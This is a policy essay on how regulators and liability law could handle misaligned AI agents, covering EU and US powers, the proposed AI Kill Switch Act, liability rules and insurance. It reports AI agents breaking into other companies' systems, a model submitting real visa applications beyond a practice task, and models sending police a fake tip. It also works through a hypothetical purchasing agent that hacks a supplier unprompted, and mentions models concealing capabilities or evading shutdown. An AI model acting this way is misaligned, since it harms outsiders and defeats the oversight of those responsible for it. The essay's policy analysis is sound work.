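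A regulator also collects incident reports, preferably in a common format so that staff can notice when different laboratories describe the same behaviour. It must then verify what companies tell it. *Catastrophic Liability* calls frontier developers' practices "often highly opaque". Inspectors have to examine the machines as well as the paperwork, as Anthropic's mistake about its supposedly offline test machines showed.

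Warning firms about an intrusion can lead them to discover similar ones by their own models. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* recounts that in the summer of 2026, news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face led Anthropic to discover break-ins by its own models. Anthropic learned of the intrusion because Hugging Face had gone public. If the agents had broken into a company that kept quiet, a regulator with a confidential report could have sent the same warning without naming anyone.

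When a warning is not enough, the regulator has to order a correction. It could tell a developer to repeat a test, add a safeguard, limit who can use a model or withdraw it. Orders short of a ban matter because an agency that can only ban a model will seldom use that power.

Finally, agencies have to coordinate. A bank's misbehaving AI agent may concern the banking regulator, the data protection authority and whoever supervises the model's developer. If each assumes that another is investigating, none of them will protect the bank's customers.

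### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a model's provider and evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. It can hire independent experts to help. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

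The Office has two sources of information besides the providers. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model, and companies that build on a model can complain about the model's provider. For example, a software firm whose fine-tuned assistant began giving deadly advice could complain to the Office if the developer had not supplied the information the Act requires.

On paper this covers most of a regulator's tasks, but it has gaps. Providers can release a model without the Office's approval. The Office can normally test for compliance only after documents have proved insufficient, although it can also test to investigate systemic risks. It is also doubtful whether the Office has authority over models that developers never release.

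### American arrangements in 2026

The US government has fewer written powers but has intervened more abruptly. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

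Early access is useful because officials can test a model before millions of people depend on it. But 30 days is short, and a developer needs to know what it must show, which a published standard would specify. A withdrawal order under export law, which Congress wrote mainly to control what goes abroad, does little to define how safe a model must be for domestic use.

At the end of September, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and signed a voluntary accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented this as working with companies instead of regulating them.

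The task force's first case came within days. Anthropic disclosed that a model had been asked to complete a practice copy of a government form. The copy would not load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer reports that the department processed none of them. The company also disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip.

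On 9 October the task force responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force gave itself until about mid-February to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build the reporting system. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

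A month later the task force changed its approach. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 12 November the task force advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months, because fear of penalties was discouraging companies from sharing information.

This is more consistent than it sounds, because the advice concerned action by agencies, so victims could presumably still sue. American aviation has had a similar arrangement for decades, under which a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoids a penalty. But that protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it applies to violations of written rules. An AI developer that promptly reports a mistake deserves some leniency for it, but not for hiding earlier mistakes or failing to fix the problem.

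### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous model, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the Commerce secretary. Companies would have to report incidents and build the means to obey such an order.

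According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally only models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. Events that could trigger an order include:

- a model trying to conceal its capabilities or evade a shutdown
- conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage
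- a loss of control over a model.

These triggers suit misalignment better than most American rules do. Officials could plausibly have called the Hugging Face intrusion a loss of control, even though it did not meet the thresholds for deaths and damage. Concealment is harder to use as a trigger, and would work best with an exception like SB 53's for tests designed to provoke it.

The maximum fine is $20 million a day. A company at the $500 million threshold would lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days. One earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep running a profitable model, at least for a while.

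A shutdown can also do harm, since hospitals and banks may rely on the model. Suppose a three-day suspension would cost customers $300 million, and the model might otherwise do $50 billion of damage. The suspension is worth its cost if the chance of that damage is 1 in 100, which makes the expected damage $500 million, but not if the chance is 1 in 200, which makes it $250 million. No official can tell those two probabilities apart in an emergency. The power to slow a model down is therefore valuable, because using it by mistake costs less than a mistaken shutdown.

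Politico reports that other governments are increasingly wary of US control over models used worldwide, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch". A statute that states publicly when the government may restrict a model might reassure those governments more than unexplained restrictions would.

### Expertise, influence, secrecy and jurisdiction

Weil doubts that agencies can understand frontier models well enough to regulate them, and expects some rules to be too strict and others too weak. Weil also says American safety rules almost entirely stifled nuclear power after Congress strengthened them in 1974. This is a good objection to having officials design training methods, but a weaker one to having them check claims, which takes less knowledge than building a model. The UK AI Security Institute caught Claude Mythos 5 exceeding a test's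 scope, although the institute's test also affected real outsiders.

Agencies may also listen too closely to the companies they supervise. Van der Merwe and colleagues think lawsuits are less vulnerable to this influence, because a company would have to sway many courts in many states, though they add that industries have long lobbied to weaken liability law too. In the United States, companies and their supervisors are already close. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House AI task force, may let industry leaders set up their own standards body, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

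Politicians can compromise an agency's independence too. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, supposedly an independent division, were asked to report informally to a White House office. A finding that a model is dangerous may be inconvenient for a president who wants it released, or useful to one who has quarrelled with its developer.

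Secrecy makes both kinds of influence hard to detect. Some secrecy is necessary, since a report explaining how a model escaped could help someone repeat it. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration withheld information about the testing framework itself. A developer can't follow a standard it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it equally. An agency could publish the general aims of its tests, the number of incidents and its reasons for each order without revealing anything dangerous.

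Jurisdiction in the United States is confused, and a company that discovers an incident might not know which agency to call. The task force's leaders include an intelligence chief and a defence official, the Commerce Department runs the AI centre, and the Federal Trade Commission has threatened legal action over product safety. FedScoop reports that Bessent also has a leading role alongside CISA, and that the June order provides for a clearing house for software vulnerabilities.

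*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study that Microsoft helped fund, argues that clearer lines between agencies would not be enough. It covers British rules on online platforms, data protection and finance, along with the EU AI Act. The British regulators mostly supervise the business that uses an AI system. That business may know nothing about faults that the developer or an integrator built in, so questioning it after a failure reveals little. For example, a bank can tell its regulator what its agent did, but not why the model's training made that likely.

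Reed and colleagues would keep banks primarily responsible but extend regulation to suppliers according to their contribution, knowledge and control. They also think regulators must act earlier, because reviewing an autonomous agent's work afterwards manages risk poorly. With annual reviews, for example, an agent can cause damage for up to a year before its work is checked.

### Federal law and the states

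American states wrote most of the binding duties on developers, and some people want federal law to override them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the dispute has continued.

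Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws worry that rules will differ from state to state. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that differing liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers, and that norms in AI are too new for courts to rely on. At a House hearing in September 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, suggested that Congress pass either a general moratorium or narrower overrides, such as one for frontier model regulation (Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025)).

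The argument for national rules instead of state ones is stronger for developing models than for using them. An employer can follow Colorado's hiring rules in Colorado and different ones elsewhere, but a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. The strictest state therefore sets the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. But so far, complying with different state laws on frontier models does not look very expensive, because the laws largely exempt small developers and a large company can meet both a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline by reporting within 72 hours.

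In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) objects that a moratorium would replace emerging forms of accountability with a regulatory vacuum. This objection is much weaker if Congress creates a regulator with similar powers at the same time. It would still matter whether states could set stricter rules than the federal one. If they could, they would be free to respond to dangers Congress had missed, but companies would get less of the uniformity they want.

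The override's scope also matters for Bessent's position, because negligence and product liability are mostly matters of state law. An override limited to testing, reporting and similar duties would leave that law in place, but one that also covered state liability would remove much of what Bessent says will keep AI safe.

### When the regulator fails

Suppose a developer tells an agency that its model has twice tried to reach the internet during tests, and the official who reads the report does nothing. A month later, the model disables a hospital's computers. The developer is still responsible, because reporting a fault does not excuse leaving it unfixed. Whether the agency is also responsible depends on how the legislature wrote its duties.

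In the United States, people generally can't sue the federal government over decisions that the law leaves to officials' judgement. They have a better chance if officials broke a specific rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that officials had licensed it without the test data the law required. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed. EU law has a similar effect, since a victim must normally prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals.

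The hospital therefore has almost no grounds to sue if the law provides only that officials "may take appropriate action" on a report, but it would have some if the law required them to assess every report of an escape within five days. However, a long list of such deadlines could make officials concentrate on meeting them instead of on the most dangerous reports, and taxpayers would pay any damages. Weil points out that officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones, so questions from a legislative committee may do more good than a lawsuit.

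Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts normally treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, though legislators can decide otherwise. If legislators let a model's approval protect its developer while immunity protected the government, they would create a responsibility gap in which an injured person had nobody to sue. Leaving the developer liable is safer, particularly if it withheld test results from the agency.

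Officials who approve models also face lopsided incentives. The public will remember who approved a model that caused a disaster, but may never hear about a useful one that an agency delayed for a year. That encourages too much caution, while pressure from companies and politicians encourages too little.

Outsiders can judge an official's decision only if they know who made it. Agencies should therefore keep a dated record of each warning, the person who received it and the reasons for the response. Informal reporting of the kind PBS News describes makes decisions harder to trace. If the Commerce Department's experts had doubts about a model and the White House wanted it released, an investigator might find no document showing which of them had decided to release it.

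## Liability rules after harm

Official records can help an investigator find out who released a dangerous model, but the people and companies it harmed also need compensation. Whether they get it depends largely on which liability rule a court applies.

Suppose the furniture retailer builds a purchasing agent on a large developer's model and tells it to secure 2,000 oak tables before the holidays. The supplier has promised its remaining stock to another shop. Without being told to, the agent finds a weakness in the supplier's ordering system, breaks in and reassigns the tables to the retailer. The supplier notices only after the lorries have left. It spends $120,000 on investigators and repairs, and loses another $280,000 in profit when the other shop takes its business elsewhere.

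This is misalignment, since neither the developer nor the retailer wanted a break-in. The supplier has lost $400,000, but the agent caused no injury or physical damage, which matters a great deal under several of the rules below. The supplier might have an easier claim under its contract with the retailer, but we assume that the contract doesn't cover anything like this.

| Rule | What the supplier must prove | Whom it would sue | Main defences |
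|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Carelessness that caused the loss | Retailer, developer or both | Reasonable care, unforeseeable harm, purely financial loss |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the loss | Developer | No better design, misuse by the retailer, purely financial loss |
| Vicarious liability | A wrong by the agent in the course of its work | Retailer | Software can't commit a wrong, or the act was outside its job |
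| Strict liability | That the agent caused a loss the rule covers | Whoever the statute names | Another cause, the supplier's own fault, a loss outside the rule |

### Fault liability

The case against the retailer is easier to prepare because the precautions are familiar. A purchasing agent needs to search catalogues and place orders, but it doesn't need tools for running its own code on other companies' systems. The retailer could also have required a manager to approve an order of this size. The case against the developer concerns training and testing, where the developer holds most of the evidence and experts may disagree about what a careful company would have done.

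Either company could argue that the break-in was unforeseeable, but that defence is getting weaker. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that only the company whose agents first did this could plead ignorance (Johnson, 2026, in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Kajunju was discussing what companies "know" under the federal hacking statute, where the argument is debatable. The argument is more convincing in negligence, where the test is foreseeability, and it applies more strongly to developers than to a small retailer that doesn't follow news about laboratory tests.

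Two other defences could matter more. As in the Hugging Face case, a US court might refuse to compensate purely financial loss, which would defeat most of the claim. If the supplier had known about the weakness in its system for months, many courts would also reduce its award for its own carelessness.

Fault liability encourages precautions that a court can check. A retailer will limit its agent's tools because a missing limit would count against it at trial. But as Shavell pointed out in 1980, the rule gives a careful company no reason to consider how often it does something risky, since it pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

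Suppose that even with every reasonable precaution, one purchasing agent in 800 breaks into a supplier each year. If each break-in causes $400,000 of harm, the average is $500 per agent a year. If the agent saves the retailer only $300 a year over employing a clerk, society would be better off with the clerk. Under fault liability, the retailer would still use the agent, because it would not have to pay for harm that occurs despite reasonable precautions.

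### Product liability

The supplier could instead sue the developer as the maker of a defective product. It need not have bought anything from the developer, but it would have to show that the model was a product, that it was defective when it left the developer's control, and that the defect caused the loss. The retailer would usually not be liable on this claim because it used the model and did not sell it.

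Many US courts require the victim of a bad design to show that a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm. The supplier would have strong evidence of this if its experts recreated the situation 1,000 times and the agent broke in 30 times, while a version with a cheap extra safeguard broke in twice. But to run this test, the supplier would need the retailer's prompts and settings and the same version of the model, which the developer may have retired.

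The developer could argue that the safeguard would have made the model much less useful, perhaps because it also blocked legitimate security work. It could also argue that the law does not cover this kind of loss. American product liability traditionally covers injuries and damage to other property, but not the profit a business loses when a customer leaves. On these facts, this limit would probably defeat most of the claim even if the model was plainly defective.

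This rule gives a developer good reason to compare its designs with its rivals' and to test known alternatives. It also encourages warnings, because failing to warn about a danger can make a product defective. A warning that agents sometimes break into other companies' systems might have helped the retailer, but not the supplier, which would never have seen it.

### Vicarious liability

If a human buyer had broken into the ordering system to get the tables, the retailer would have been liable as the buyer's employer, however careful it had been. Johnson reported that Paul Ohm made a similar comparison at the Senate hearing on rogue agents. Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's incidents, they would read like a criminal indictment containing a confession.

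A court can't simply make that substitution because the agent has committed no tort for the retailer to be liable for, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out. Courts could ask whether the act would have been a tort if a human had done it. LawAI calls this the "Fictive Approach" and worries that it would make courts overlook important differences between people and AI systems.

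This worry is reasonable in the case of the purchasing agent, because a court would have to decide whether to compare the agent with a sensible human buyer or with other agents. An agent can read a supplier's entire terms of use in seconds, so perhaps a court should expect more of it than of a person, but it may also miss something obvious to any clerk. Deliberate wrongs are even harder to judge, because the court would have to decide what counts as a software agent's intention.

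LawAI would rather have the law treat AI systems in their own right, including by giving agents actual duties. The agent would not have to pay anything. If it had a duty not to enter other companies' computers without permission, its breach would be a basis for holding the retailer liable.

Even then, the retailer could argue that the break-in was outside the agent's job. That argument would be difficult to make here, since the agent broke in to get the tables it had been told to get. It would be easier if the agent had used the supplier's servers to mine cryptocurrency. The retailer might also argue that the developer is more like the employer because it trained the agent and can change its behaviour. Courts settle similar disputes about temporary workers mainly by asking who controlled the work, which here would usually be the retailer.

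A retailer that is liable for harm its agents cause, however careful it was, will want agents with good safety records. This puts pressure on the developer only through its customers. That may be enough if customers can tell safe models from dangerous ones, but a small shop probably can't.

### Strict liability

Under a general strict liability rule, the supplier would not have to prove carelessness, a defect or a wrong by the agent. The supplier would still have to prove that the agent caused the loss, which could be difficult if an ordinary criminal had broken into the same system that week.

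American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. They consider, among other things, whether the activity remains highly dangerous when people take reasonable care and how common it is. Using an AI purchasing agent would probably not qualify, because many businesses use such agents and most of the agents never attack anyone. A legislature would therefore have to create a strict liability rule for them and choose who pays.

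Weil argues that strict liability rewards untried precautions. It also makes a company count the harm that precautions don't prevent when it decides whether to use an agent at all. A strictly liable retailer would give up an agent that saves $300 a year and causes $500 of harm, but would keep one that saves $5,000 and causes the same harm.

The rule can make victims less careful. A supplier that expects full compensation, for example, has less reason to repair its own systems. Legislators can address this by reducing the award when the victim was at fault.

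### Four American proposals

None of the following proposals is law. They differ in which harms they cover as well as in how much a victim must prove.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | Standard | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in limited cases | Carelessness, failure to warn, broken promises or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Injury, property damage, mental distress, financial and reputational loss |
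| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Recklessness for operators, missing safeguards for developers | Damage or loss from hacking |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Strict, if reasonable care is no defence | Harm that agents do to third parties |
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill | Frontier developers | Strict | Catastrophes only |

#### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley's bill is less radical than it might sound. They based it partly on a model product liability act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

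The bill would remove two of the supplier's difficulties. It counts financial injury as harm, and it would let a court infer a defect from the incident itself if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one. So the supplier might not have to identify which part of the training went wrong.

However, the supplier might not be able to sue. The text submitted to the U.S. Congress has a section on developers' liability for harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes companies. But the section that creates the right to sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals, their legal representatives and classes of individuals. Unless the sponsors meant to exclude companies, they should add them to that list.

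The retailer would probably pay nothing under the bill. A deployer takes on the developer's liability if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it, and the retailer did neither. A deployer may also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, a retailer that carelessly gave its agent powerful tools could get itself dismissed from the case. The supplier could still sue for negligence under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

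The bill is more useful to the 50,000 customers in the earlier example who bought unnecessary warranties. They are individuals who lost money, so they could sue together. But they would be suing the developer, even though the retailer set the sales target.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would apply to every lawsuit begun after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. That would help people who had already been harmed, but it couldn't make past conduct safer.

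#### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to address the problem of intent, which makes prosecution difficult when an agent breaks into a system by itself. Because the bill covers only hacking, it fits the supplier's case better than any other proposal but would not help customers whom an agent lied to.

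Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, what their agents could do. This is essentially a fault standard. After the incidents of 2026, a frontier developer could hardly deny knowing that its models can break into computers, so most cases would depend on what safeguards are reasonable.

The rule for operators is less clear. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, it covers operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. On that wording, the retailer might be liable just because it knew it was running an agent, but a court would have to decide what it means for software to be reckless. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage. The retailer did not know this, so it would not be liable.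 Congress could avoid the problem by making liability depend on whether the *operator* was reckless in how it set up and supervised the agent. Hawley seemed to have this in mind before the announcement, when he spoke of making users liable for "reckless deployment" (Roll Call).

The penalties would be criminal as well as civil, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government. 葉 reports that Murphy said executives could go to prison. That threat may influence executives at a company that could easily afford a fine, but prison is hard to justify if all they did was misjudge a safeguard.

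Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, doubts that amending the Act would necessarily help, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. A statute written around "AI agents" could indeed become dated quickly, but the current law's neutrality is part of the problem, because in practice it rests on the assumption that a person decides to break in.

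#### The CLAIM Act

Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026 (Targeted News Service). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The supplier is a typical third party because it did not choose the model or the retailer's settings.

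If reasonable care is no defence, the draft amounts to strict liability for developers. The supplier would need to prove little more than the agent's act and the supplier's own loss, which would give it a far stronger claim than it has under existing law. The developer would also have to pay even if its model was as safe as anyone could make it and the retailer had ignored every instruction. Whether that is fair depends on whether the developer can recover money from the retailer afterwards.

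#### The catastrophic harm bill

The supplier would recover nothing under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, because a $400,000 loss is far below the bill's thresholds for a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The bill exempts deployers, and it would not let a developer defend itself by arguing that its model had acted on its own.

The Future of Life Institute measures the harm either per event or over any 12-month period. This improves on California's "single incident" rule because it can include the same failure repeated many times. At $400,000 each, 2,500 break-ins in a year would add up to $1 billion. But the bill counts property damage, which a court might not read to include investigators' fees or lost customers.

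The institute argues for strict liability partly on the grounds that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when only the developer can see how it designed and trained the model. The supplier would have the same problem, so this argument doesn't explain why the rule should apply only to catastrophes. The better reason for the limit is that legislators may find it easier to accept a severe rule that applies rarely.

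### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive, which did not make clear whether software counted as a product. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

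A victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts consider whether the product can keep learning or acquire new features after its sale. A developer that controls its model through updates can remain liable for defects that appear later.

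The rules on evidence should help people harmed by language models. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may have to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut the presumption.

Yet the purchasing agent's victim would recover nothing, for three separate reasons:

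- only natural persons can claim under the directive, and the supplier is a company
- it does not cover property used exclusively for business, or data used for professional purposes
- it does not cover purely financial loss.

The last exclusion would also defeat claims by the customers who bought unnecessary warranties. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. A faulty heater or car usually causes harms of these kinds. Misaligned agents will cause many harms of other kinds, because agents mostly work with money, messages and business records.

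Even a claim for physical injury could be hard to bring under the directive. The customer who got an electric shock after following the fine-tuned assistant's advice suffered a kind of harm the directive covers, but the directive does not treat information as a product. The software company could argue that his complaint is about information, and he would have to persuade the court that the defect was in the software that produced it.

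Companies also keep a defence for development risks. They can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge, at the time the product was sold or still under their control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The company's own ignorance of the defect is not enough. The defence could protect a developer from liability for a completely new kind of misalignment, but not for one that researchers had already described. Member states that meet the directive's conditions may remove the defence for certain kinds of product.

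#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help victims who sue under national fault-based rules. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached a duty of care, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused what the AI system did. Companies as well as individuals could have used these rules.

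These rules would have given the supplier only limited help. A purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The supplier would still have had to prove that the retailer or the developer was at fault. If it did, the presumption of causation might have spared it from showing exactly how the fault, such as a gap in the developer's safety training, led the agent to break in. But for a lower-risk system, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

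The main effect of the withdrawal, then, is that claimants excluded by the Product Liability Directive will not get help with proving their cases. They now depend on national law, which varies. French law compensates purely financial loss fairly readily, while German law generally does not when the cause was mere carelessness. Victims of the same break-in could therefore be fully compensated under French law but receive nothing under German law.

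### What a California statute and two courts have settled

#### AB 316

If the supplier sued in California, AB 316 would stop both the developer and the retailer from blaming the agent's autonomy. A company would most naturally make that excuse after a misaligned act, but the statute doesn't mention misalignment and also applies to plain errors.

The supplier would still have to prove its claim, and companies can present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A retailer that can't argue "the agent did it by itself" may therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The two arguments are nearly the same, but foreseeability depends on evidence, and that evidence has become less favorable to companies.

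#### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida.

In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Google remained a defendant, partly because Garcia alleged that it supplied a component of the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death.

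The ruling makes it easier to sue over a chatbot under product liability law, but it doesn't bind other courts and didn't directly concern misalignment. Garcia alleged that the company had deliberately made its characters human-like and absorbing, and had failed to protect children. On that account, the chatbots did largely what their designers wanted, with terrible results. A misalignment claim would have had to show that the chatbots pursued something nobody wanted. Product liability law doesn't require plaintiffs to make that distinction, which helps victims because few could ever establish what a model was pursuing.

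#### The German ruling on Google

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, so Google couldn't defend itself as a neutral search engine that only pointed to other people's pages.

As far as is known, the summaries were wrong because of error, not misalignment. The ruling is still relevant because the court didn't need to ask why the model produced false text. A company that publishes a model's words as its own may be liable for them whatever the cause. The same reasoning could help a customer whom a retailer's agent deceived, since the agent speaks for the retailer. It would help the supplier less, because the supplier's complaint is about what the agent did rather than what it said.

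### Whether strict liability would deter useful models

Some opponents of strict liability argue that developers would withhold or weaken useful models if they had to pay for all the harm those models caused. At the Senate hearing, Senators Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed the need to keep up with China, according to Roll Call. They weren't discussing strict liability in particular, but a rule that slowed American developers would worry them for the same reason.

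Vaccines provide the best evidence for this objection. In the 1980s, a wave of lawsuits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough led two of its three American manufacturers to leave the market. The remaining one estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). In 1986 Congress set up a compensation fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, to handle most of these claims.

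A vaccine protects many people who don't pay for it, so its maker receives only part of its value but could face a claim for every injury. A purchasing agent is different, because the retailer receives most of the benefit. If the agent saves $5,000 and causes an average of $500 of harm a year, the developer could add $500 to the price and the retailer would still buy it. Strict liability would drive off the market only agents that were worth less than the harm they did.

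The objection is therefore stronger for some models than for others. A developer that gives a model to medical researchers for free can't raise its price to cover the risk, and the patients who eventually benefit don't pay it. A legislature could exempt such uses or subsidise their insurance. Keeping to traditional rules would not necessarily avoid the problem either, since the vaccine companies faced ordinary product liability claims.

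### Defining a defect in a model

Product law distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A car whose brake cable was badly fitted has a manufacturing defect because it differs from what the maker intended, and the maker is liable even if it was careful. If the cable is too thin in every car, the design is defective, and in many states the victim must show that a better design was available.

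A misaligned model does not fit neatly into the category of either manufacturing or design defects. Its behaviour differs from what the developer intended, as with a product that has a badly fitted cable, which suggests a manufacturing defect. But every copy of the model has the same weights and therefore the same fault, which looks more like a design defect.

The supplier's case could depend on whether the court judges each of the model's actions or the model as a whole. Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. If a court compared each action with the developer's document, nearly every misaligned action would be a defect, and product liability would become almost strict. This would also encourage developers to publish vaguer documents. If the court judged the model as a whole, it might accept one break-in a year for every 800 agents because the product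 is useful, much as people accept the side effects of good medicines.

The Future of Life Institute tries to make the question easier in its separate product liability bill, which lists factors for courts to consider, including the developer's testing, security and monitoring after release, and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. A developer could not escape liability merely by providing a stop button that nobody could have pressed quickly enough. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

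Judges could apply such a list, and it would make outcomes more predictable. But most of it concerns how carefully the developer behaved, so the test would be close to a negligence test. The bill also doesn't expressly require developers to keep the model itself, which the supplier's experts would need for their 1,000 test runs.

Defects in a language model are hard to define, which is a good argument against relying on product liability alone. Strict liability for harm avoids this problem because it does not require proof of a defect. In the supplier's case, everyone can agree that the agent broke into the ordering system even if they disagree about what was wrong with the model.

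### Pricing an unlimited risk

Developers also object that they can't price a risk with no upper limit or buy insurance for it. The strength of this objection depends on whether accidents happen separately or all at once.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 purchasing agents in use, each with one chance in 800 a year of causing a $400,000 break-in. If the break-ins are independent, the developer should expect about 125 a year, costing $50 million. The number would usually stay within about 22 of that average, so the yearly cost would usually stay within roughly $9 million of $50 million. An insurer could cover this without much trouble once it had a few years of data.

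Now suppose the agents share a flaw that makes all 100,000 of them break in during one year out of 800 and has no effect in the other years. The average cost is still $50 million a year, but the bad year costs $40 billion. Few insurers would cover that loss on their own, and they couldn't estimate its likelihood from any amount of ordinary claims data. Copies of one model are far more alike than cars or employees are, so shared failures should be taken seriously.

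A developer can't pay out more than it owns, so victims bear any losses beyond that. Trout proposes capping liability and making insurance compulsory, which would guarantee victims some money but weaken the developer's incentive to prevent losses above the cap. The EU's 1985 directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect, but the new directive drops that option.

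ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on liability for autonomous AI, calls for more research into combining approaches, and the pricing problem suggests one combination. Strict liability is most practical for frequent, moderate losses like the supplier's, which companies can estimate and add to their prices. For a disaster that affects everyone at once, it would need a cap, compulsory insurance or public money. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill does nearly the opposite, applying strict liability only to the losses that are hardest to price and leaving a $400,000 break-in to existing law.

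## Dividing compensation among several liable parties

Whichever liability rule applies, a court may find that the developer and the deployer caused the same loss. It must then decide how much each pays, and who bears the shortfall if one of them cannot pay.

Suppose an agent like the furniture retailer's breaks into a much larger supplier's systems and causes a $10 million loss. The court assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, which skipped a test that would have exposed the behaviour. It assigns the other 40% to the deployer, which gave the agent tools it didn't need. The deployer can pay only $1 million.

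### Who bears the missing $3 million

Under several-only liability, each company owes only its own share. ("Several" is an old legal word for "separate".) The developer pays $6 million and the deployer pays $1 million of the $4 million it owes, so the supplier gets $7 million.

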